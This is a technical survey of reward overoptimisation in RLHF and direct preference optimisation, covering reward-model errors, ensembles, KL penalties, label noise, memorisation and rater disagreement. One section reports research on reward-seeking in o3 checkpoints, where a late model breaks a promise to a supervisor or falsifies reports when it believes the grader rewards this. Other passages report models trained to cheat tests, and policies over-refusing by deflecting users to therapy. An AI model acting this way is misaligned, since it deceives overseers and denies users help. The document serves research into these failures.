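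The same KL divergence in nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy to reach a given reward, as Lambert also points out. Some of that movement doesn't affect quality. For example, a policy that drifts from "Hi" to "Hello" in every email has a higher KL divergence but writes equally good emails. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the learned score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

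With more feedback, the decline started later and was less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons didn't change the gold reward at all, while training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Larger reward models also had a smaller β. A larger policy made little difference. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion weights as with 1.2 billion.

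These labels had no noise, and the gold reward was itself a model's output. The curves therefore leave out the further error that arises when raters choose an answer that only looks like what they want.

### Checking the score with a second reward model

A developer who uses human raters has no gold reward to plot, and the learned score doesn't show when that reward has peaked. Asking people to compare successive versions of the policy would show this, but it is slow and expensive. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used a cheaper test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second only to score the results.

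To detect over-optimisation, researchers can train two reward models on separate halves of the feedback, train the policy against the first, and score it with both. If the first reward model has memorised a quirk of its half, the second is unlikely to share it. In one experiment, the two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, so part of the apparent progress was specific to its half of the data. Larger reward models, of up to 52 billion weights, were more robust than smaller ones.

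Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss errors present in both halves of the data. If raters in both halves favour confident answers, both reward models will score those answers higher, and the scores will rise together. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that the two reward models also share pretraining data, which makes them more alike and may hide part of the problem. Agreement between the scores is therefore only weak evidence that the policy is improving, though disagreement is still a good reason to stop optimising.

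### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they didn't find a simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is below log M, the policy could safely move further. If K is above log M, the data don't support the extra movement, and the policy risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

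Because of the square root and the logarithm, each additional comparison raises the attainable gain by less. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons, a hundredfold increase, raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8. If K is large enough not to matter, the attainable gain rises by a factor of the square root of 13.8/9.2, or about 22%. Halving a set of 100,000 comparisons for the split-data test would lower the attainable gain by only about 3%.

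The formula comes from a simplified model. The true rewards of a large number of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt, a randomly chosen fraction q of the answers is relevant. The starting policy picks answers independently of their rewards, so its average reward is 0. The trained policy picks a relevant answer based on the comparisons.

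The proof that no method can do better has two halves. The first uses only the KL limit. A standard inequality from information theory says that, for any quantity f,

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the old policy)

Let f be t times the reward, where t is any positive number. Under the old policy the choice has nothing to do with the rewards, so the last term is at most t²/2, a property of the normal distribution. Dividing by t gives

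gain ≤ K/t + t/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K). A policy limited to 4 nats can therefore gain at most 2.8 standard deviations, however good its feedback is.

The second half uses only the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2qM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the relevant answers that appear in the data. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly, and a calculation like the first one, with log(1 + 2qM) in place of K, gives

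gain ≤ √(2 log(1 + 2qM))

Both limits apply at once, so the lower one counts. The limits are nearly achievable. If raters compare every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers, a policy that uses the resulting ranking reaches the same growth rate, with a smaller constant. Noisy labels lower the constant further but leave the growth rate unchanged.

In this theoretical model, a comparison provides no information about answers that aren't in the data. A real reward model is useful because it generalises. For example, a complaint about one email with emojis should also lower the scores of similar emails that aren't in the data. The fraction q only loosely represents this generalisation, so the theory alone is weak evidence about real training.

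The experiment is stronger evidence. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the gold reward. Smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The researchers tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. They repeated this with a method that reweights the sampled answers according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

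The curve a + b√log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95 to 96% with a third of the labels flipped at random. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse. But log M fit nearly as well as √log M, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The 22% figure also assumes that a is zero.

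Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels, and the gold rewards were not quite normally distributed on the four prompts they checked. Their recommended KL limit is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because so much of the policy's movement has nothing to do with reward. With a million comparisons, the limit would be at most 14 or 15 nats, yet useful reinforcement learning runs often go well beyond that.

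The formula suggests that it is hard to set a single KL limit that suits both rare and common requests. If a user's complaint about emojis in an email to their boss becomes one preference pair, and nothing else in the data is relevant to such emails, there are only two relevant answers and the useful KL budget is log 3, or 1.1 nats. For a common request with 20,000 relevant answers, it is 9.9 nats. This comparison stretches the model, which assumes the same q for every prompt, but a standard KL penalty does apply one weight to both requests.

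Bai and colleagues saw a similar imbalance between feedback on helpfulness and feedback on harmlessness. Some of their early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting was an easy way to score well on harmlessness, so these policies were over-optimised for harmlessness while they could still improve on helpfulness. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

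### Limiting the policy's movement

A KL penalty can keep the policy away from the part of the curve where gold reward falls, but it doesn't correct the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's weight. The penalty worked like early stopping, making training settle earlier on the same curve. At any given distance, it also raised the learned score but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on training settings, so neither view is settled.

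Early stopping has the same limitation, and the developer needs a second reward model or new human judgements to know when to stop.

Some developers omit the penalty or give it very little weight. Bai and colleagues set its weight to 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to two large-scale training recipes from 2025 that omit it, and argues that developers who tighten the limit are still optimising the wrong objective, but over a smaller set of policies. However, at least one of those recipes used rule-based rewards, and a rule that checks an answer usually has fewer errors to exploit than a score learned from a few thousand opinions.

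### Combining several reward models

Using an ensemble of reward models addresses the errors themselves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores. The first takes the mean. The second takes the lowest score, so a low score from one reward model is enough to hold an answer back. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises answers whose scores differ between reward models. The table applies all three methods to three invented drafts of the email to the boss.

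| Draft | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and polite | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Poor, but one model overrates it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Poor, but all five overrate it | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks the second draft above the good one. The two cautious methods avoid that mistake, but none of the three methods catches the third draft.

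Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion weights and, in some experiments, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy.

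Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. So a KL penalty doesn't correct a reward model's errors, but it can be useful once an ensemble has removed many of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human-labelled comparisons. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. But when two of them came from different pretraining runs, they gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

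Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. These win rates were measured using a larger reward model trained on the same data, so the absolute figures may be too high.

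Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers were lists, equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy shortened them and removed their numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

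The contrast with Coste and colleagues is probably due largely to the labels. The label noise in their experiments was random, and random errors tend to cancel. Human raters share preferences, and every member of an ensemble learns them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that would be best for the average reward model. Independent errors therefore disappear, but a bias common to all the members remains.

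Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one takes less, because the resulting model scores an answer in a single pass. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, researchers had applied this only to reward models with the same pretraining. Those form the least diverse ensembles, so weight averaging is unlikely to remove errors that more diverse ensembles still have. It also leaves no separate scores to compare, which rules out both cautious methods.

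### Collecting comparisons on the current policy's answers

Correcting errors that every reward model shares requires new data, and the most useful data come from the current policy's answers. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies about once a week. Raters compared answers from the latest policies, and the researchers trained the next reward model on these comparisons together with the earlier ones. If a policy had begun to turn every answer into a list, raters would see pairs of lists and could judge which list in each pair was worse.

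To check that the benefit didn't come simply from more data, the researchers trained a policy on each of two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset contained only answers from early models. The other was an equal mixture of early answers, answers that a reward model had selected, and answers from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

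New comparisons become harder to learn from as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model correctly ranked 74% of pairs of early answers but only 67% of pairs from the latest policies. Trained policies also write less varied answers, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated rounds should help. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and every new reward model is as good near its own starting point as the first one was, the total gain is

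d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round gains at most 1.36, while four rounds covering the same total distance would gain 3.24. The second figure is probably too high, because it assumes that α and β stay the same while the comparisons get harder. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for improvement.

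### When the policy learns to follow the grader

All these safeguards deal with errors in the score. Reinforcement learning can also teach a policy a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whether the grader is a reward model, a set of automatic tests or any other process that scores answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They looked for it in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

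A policy that follows the grader and one that serves the user behave identically when the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another; in a second copy's documents, the styles were swapped. If the model's code switched to whichever style the grader supposedly rewarded, the model was following the grader. For other pairs of copies, the researchers replaced the users or the grader with the company's leadership or a fictional EU law.

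Later versions of the model followed the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to anything it read in the documents.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports an honesty test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

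| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was more honest than the other version when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it did not. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

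The measurement also gave sensible results on models with known habits. In one test of coding style, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised the effect of the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The trend across the o3 versions was strong on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but weaker and less certain on two other sets of coding tasks. The invented documents described automatic graders of code, so the results may not carry over to reward models that learn from human comparisons of emails.

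Reward-seeking is a different problem from fitting noise, because a policy can learn it from a perfectly accurate grader. If a reward model overrates curt emails, more comparisons can correct the error. But suppose the grader correctly marks down emojis in emails to the boss. One policy drops them because the user asked, and another because the grader penalises them. Both write the same emails in training and get the same reward, so neither an ensemble nor a second reward model could distinguish them. They would differ only when the grader's scores didn't match what the user wanted, or when the policy had reason to think it wasn't being graded.

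## Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the last two steps of the standard recipe: fitting a reward model and training the policy against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can act as its own reward model, so it can be trained directly on the comparisons. This is simpler and takes less compute, but without a separate reward model in between, each individual judgement by a rater acts directly on the policy's weights.

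### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for a reward r:

policy(answer) = reference(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Calculating Z would mean summing over every possible answer. DPO avoids this by turning the formula round to find the reward that a given policy implies:

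r = β log(policy(answer) / reference(answer)) + β log Z

An answer therefore has a high implied reward if the policy writes it much more often than the reference model does. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers to a prompt share the same Z, so it cancels, which leaves the *margin*, the gap between the two answers' log-probability changes from the reference model:

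margin = log(policy(preferred) / reference(preferred)) − log(policy(rejected) / reference(rejected))

The probability of the rater's choice is p = σ(β × margin), and the loss is −log p, as for the reward model. Each training step raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

Suppose training doubles the probability of the plain email to the boss and halves the probability of the one with emojis. The margin is then log 4, or 1.4 nats. With β = 0.1, a common setting, p has risen only from 0.50 to 0.53, so training continues to widen the margin.

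### Why the KL penalty stops restraining the policy

A large β may not keep the policy near the reference model, even though DPO's derivation includes the KL penalty. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Like the reward model's loss, DPO's loss has no minimum on a pair that a rater has judged only once, so the best policy never writes the rejected answer, whatever β is.

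β still affects how quickly the policy gets there. A p of 0.99 needs a margin of 46 nats with β = 0.1 but only 4.6 with β = 1. A developer who stops early will therefore see β working as expected, even though it has no effect on where training would eventually end.

When raters disagree, the target is finite, as it was for the reward model, so the penalty takes effect again. If they split seven to three, the best margin is 8.5 nats with β = 0.1 and 0.85 nats with β = 1. But small panels often agree by chance, and the best margin is then infinite again. If 80% of all raters would prefer the plain draft, a panel of three will be unanimous 52% of the time.

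In the two-step method, early stopping and regularisation keep the reward model's scores finite, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy in the next step. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model makes the two-step method more robust than DPO. DPO training can also be stopped early, but it has no separate stage for limiting the scores.

Their experiments are tiny. One uses three possible answers and a single comparison of each pair, in which A beats B and C, and B beats C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave A all the probability at every β they tried. This confirms the algebra but is weak evidence of how soon a language model would overfit in this way.

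### Where each repair stops

Several fixes give the margin a finite target. The table compares them on a single pair judged by one rater, with the KL weight set to 0.1. The last column assumes the reference model is equally likely to produce either draft.

| Method | Margin at which training stops | Resulting odds of plain over emoji draft |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | never | unlimited |
| DPO with 10% label smoothing | 22 nats | 3.5 billion to 1 |
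| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | 5 nats | 148 to 1 |
| Noise-corrected DPO, 10% flips | never | unlimited |

Label smoothing trains p towards 0.9 instead of 1, which gives a margin of log 9 divided by β. That margin is finite, but so large that the policy would practically never write the emoji draft.

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, which changes what the policy maximises. In place of a reward with no upper limit, it uses the probability that an answer beats another answer drawn at random. Suppose the two drafts are the only possible answers, each equally likely to be drawn, and the plain one always wins. It then has a win rate of 75%, because half the time it meets itself and ties, while the emoji draft has 25%. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by the KL weight, which IPO calls τ, gives the target margin, and the loss is the squared distance from it:

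loss = (margin − 1/(2τ))²

This loss pushes the margin back down if it exceeds 5 nats. If seven out of ten raters prefer the plain draft, the ten targets average 2 nats. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats the diagnosis that DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the KL term, and bases one of its methods on IPO.

The same KL weight has different effects in IPO and label smoothing, so the table exaggerates the contrast between them. With β = 0.44, smoothed DPO would also stop at 5 nats, but no setting would make plain DPO stop there.

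A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still favour that answer. If the reference model favours the emoji draft by 8 nats, reaching a target of 5 nats leaves that draft 20 times as likely as the plain one. Long answers can easily differ by 8 nats because log-probabilities add up over tokens. Halving τ would double the target, but it would do so for every pair, including mislabelled ones.

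### Correcting for mistaken labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, treat noise as a separate problem from certainty. They assume that each label has the same probability ε of having been flipped at random, and define

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the label as given − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Label smoothing lacks this property because it adds assumed flips to labels that already contain real ones. If 60% of the labels on a clear-cut pair are right and smoothing assumes 40% flips, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the correct preference a probability of 0.52.

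The two remedies therefore have opposite effects on the update. With ε = 0.1, smoothing lowers every pair's weight by 0.1, while the correction raises it by 0.125. On a lone pair, the corrected loss falls without limit, so it trains the model toward the label even more strongly than DPO does. Only other pairs with similar content can cancel the effect of a mistaken label.

The method guarantees that the policy's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The guarantee holds if the flip rate ε is known, the policy is of a simplified type whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and the comparisons cover those features well. Noise raises the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 for 10% flips and 25 for 40%.

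Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs, both with clean labels and with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier. With clean labels, DPO and the two-step method both reached an average reward of 0.99. The table shows the results with flipped labels.

| Loss | Trained directly on pairs | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
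|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| IPO | 0.82 | not tested |

The correction worked best in both columns, but the noise was exactly the kind it assumes. Its advantage was smaller on dialogue, where the researchers set ε to 0.1 and used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers improved over the starting model's by 51% with the correction, 46% with DPO and 39% with smoothing.

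Choosing ε is hard with real raters. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data, so an assumed rate of 10% may be too low. *RE-PO* lists causes such as unclear instructions, differences in expertise and careless rating, which won't affect every label equally.

### Penalising moves beyond the data

Even when the labels are correct, the policy can become more likely to produce bad answers that nobody has compared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. The penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes only 6.9 to the average. The chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself, so the same answer contributes 1,000.

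DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability before. χPO adds a chi-squared penalty with a one-line change, replacing that logarithm with the ratio plus its logarithm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets an answer become up to about 22,000 times as likely as before training, while the chi-squared penalty limits this to roughly 11 times.

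One of their examples shows the effect. Suppose the reference model writes a mediocre email, worth 0.5, half the time. It writes an excellent one, worth 1, and a terrible one, worth 0, 5% of the time each, and the rest of its emails are also worth 0. The comparisons happen to include neither the excellent nor the terrible email, and the learned reward confuses the two. With β = 0.1, the formulas for the best policy under each penalty give these results:

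| Policy | Writes the mediocre email | Writes the terrible email | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

Both policies believe the same wrong reward. DPO stakes nearly everything on it, while χPO moves mostly towards the email that the data support.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's policy will be nearly as good as any policy that the comparisons cover well, and that the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that training might produce, including very unusual ones. The χPO proof assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reference model generated the answers, that the model can represent the best policy under the new penalty, and that implied rewards stay within known limits.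 The best value of β depends on quantities that a developer can't measure, although a weaker guarantee holds without knowing them.

The new penalty doesn't give a single preference pair a finite target for the gap in implied reward, since the loss has the same shape as before. χPO therefore clips the gap, so a pair stops driving updates once its gap reaches a fixed size. The researchers also show that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, a popular alternative, does not provide the same protection in general.

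### Decline within the first epoch

Direct methods can overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β for each of three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss becomes zero at a margin of 1/β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

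As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well. With the loosest limits on KL divergence, policies performed best after only a quarter of the first epoch.

At that point the policy had not trained on any pair twice, so repeated fitting of the same labels can't explain the decline. The researchers point to a shift in probability toward answers outside the data. The loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't control how much probability other answers receive. Suppose there are three possible answers, and two raters disagree about which of the first two is better. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that almost always writes the third, which nobody has judged.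 When the researchers trained a small network on a single pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, and the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell.

IPO also failed in that small test. This is consistent with *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which points out that IPO controls the gap between two answers but not how far each one moves from the reference model. IPO did better on summaries, where its policies moved less from the reference model and the largest showed little or no overoptimisation. SLiC did no better than DPO despite having a finite target for the margin, perhaps because its loss is flat beyond the target, whereas IPO's loss pulls the margin back.

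A developer can't rely on the usual training statistics to spot the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the policy's implied rewards ranked correctly had almost no relation to its win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A length penalty didn't prevent the decline, so someone still has to judge the model's answers at several points within the epoch.

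### Reproducing the training examples

A policy can also overfit by memorizing the wording of a preferred answer, which is a privacy risk if a user wrote that answer. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, measured how often this happens. They generated 6,554 Python examples and trained models on them in several ways. They gave each model the code around a missing piece and checked whether it filled the gap with a near copy of the original. They counted a copy only if a control model not trained on the example failed to produce it.

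Some examples tested whether models reproduced a piece of ordinary code, and others whether they reproduced invented file paths containing people's names.

| Training | Model | Ordinary code reproduced | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion weights) | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
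| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

On ordinary code, a model trained with IPO reproduced about as many training examples as a model trained to imitate them. This makes sense because a direct method raises the probability of the preferred answer's exact tokens. In the two-step method, only the reward model trains on those tokens. The policy generates its own answers and gets a score for each, and a score contains too little information to pass on a whole line of code.

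The comparison is weakened because IPO and reinforcement learning started from different models. But the gap on ordinary code is roughly twentyfold, so the difference in models is unlikely to explain all of it. The file paths support a weaker conclusion, since IPO almost never reproduced them. Pappu and colleagues also tested IPO rather than DPO. DPO might reproduce more, since IPO's target limits how far it pushes each pair, but that is a guess.

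A reward model doesn't prevent other kinds of overfitting. When the researchers made the KL penalty very small, the reinforcement learning policy didn't copy any examples, but it became useless because it wrote nothing but "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. The reward model had probably learned to score comments highly because they made up between 40% and 50% of the lines in the ordinary examples.

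The two-step method also doesn't erase everything a model memorised earlier. Of 319 examples that a model had memorised during supervised fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorised after reinforcement learning. This matters for DPO too, because when developers don't have the model that wrote the pairs, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues advise them to create a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the kind of training that led to the most copying in these tests.

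### When a separate reward model is worth the cost

DPO's main advantage is that more people can use it. The developer needs only the policy, a frozen reference model and a file of pairs, and the policy doesn't generate answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights and found that it controlled sentiment better than reinforcement learning and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with simpler code and more stable training. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce the two-step recipe when DPO appeared in May 2023. It took them until about autumn to find data and settings that worked, and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed.

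The argument for a separate reward model is that it dampens the effect of individual labels on the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes. A developer can keep this regularisation without reinforcement learning by training the policy to match a reward model's scores, as *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) does. Each pair then has its own finite target. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.85 gives a target margin of 8.5 nats. The method did about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when they were biased.

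But a reward model filters well only if it is trained well. In the film review test with 40% of labels flipped, the standard two-step method did worse than plain DPO. A separate reward model therefore seems most worthwhile when the preferred answers contain private text or when most pairs have only one label, as long as the developer also regularises it. For a large set of public comparisons, a direct method is a reasonable choice if the developer checks the model's answers often.

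On-policy pairs, in which the current policy writes both drafts, can narrow the gap. Like the fresh comparisons that helped Bai and colleagues' reward models, they help DPO by letting raters judge the answers that the policy has started to favour, which a fixed set of pairs doesn't allow. Huang and colleagues note that such feedback reduces overoptimisation but is often too expensive to collect. On-policy pairs should also reduce copying, because the policy could already write the preferred answer.

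On-policy training also changes IPO's target. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), earlier work showed that IPO with online comparisons amounts to training the policy against itself until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no other policy could gain an advantage over it. The variant IPO-MD draws answers from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, which keeps the new pairs from drifting too far from the reference model.

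If a fixed reward model supplies the new labels, the policy can learn to exploit that model's errors, just as it can in reinforcement learning. Fresh human labels avoid this, but each new pair usually still gets only one label, so DPO's target for that pair remains infinite. Human labeling also requires people who are willing to keep comparing new drafts. A company can pay raters to do this every week, but a user who complained once about emojis in an email to their boss probably won't want to review a hundred more.

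## Raters who err, disagree or have unusual tastes

A developer who has only one judgement of a pair of answers usually can't tell why the rater made it. Suppose a rater compares two emails asking their boss for Friday off and picks the one with emojis. The rater may have clicked the wrong button, or may just like emojis. Or their boss may be an old friend who uses emojis in every message, in which case the draft with emojis is the better email for this person. The training data look the same in all three cases, because they record only the prompt, the two drafts and which one the rater picked.

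Ideally, a rater's slip would not affect the model, a rater's taste would affect only answers to people who share it, and a choice that depends on circumstances would affect answers only in those circumstances. Combining many people's judgements works well for slips but can produce the wrong result when people really differ.

### Slips and unstable judgements

People often contradict their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

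Some of these judgements may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in the PRISM dataset who scored exactly the same prompt and answer more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that in 25 of these, the content gave nobody a reason to prefer anything. For example, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers picked these cases because the scores conflicted, so they don't show how common such conflicts are. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored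 by the same person, about 20% had scores at least 15 points apart.

Averaging several labellers' judgements reduces this kind of noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeller agreed with the researchers' choice of summary 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. Independent mistakes would produce nearly the same figures. If everyone, including the researchers, independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher on 78%.

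However, raters' errors don't always cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has shown that removing them would produce a better reward model, so it's unclear whether a developer should. When Stiennon and colleagues left out workers who agreed less often with the researchers, their reward model did not improve, and keeping low-confidence labels in the data worked better than removing them.

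### Disagreements that more votes don't settle

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length played a part in 38% of them in one dataset and 44% in the other. For example, raters disagreed about whether a 53-word or a 356-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better. Other common causes were formatting and prompts that people could reasonably read in two ways. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters missed or took less seriously, played a part in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement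 therefore came from differences in taste or interpretation, and asking more people would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

Reward models trained on these datasets scored disputed pairs about as decisively as pairs the raters agreed on. This happened even when the researchers trained the models on every rater's label instead of the majority's choice.

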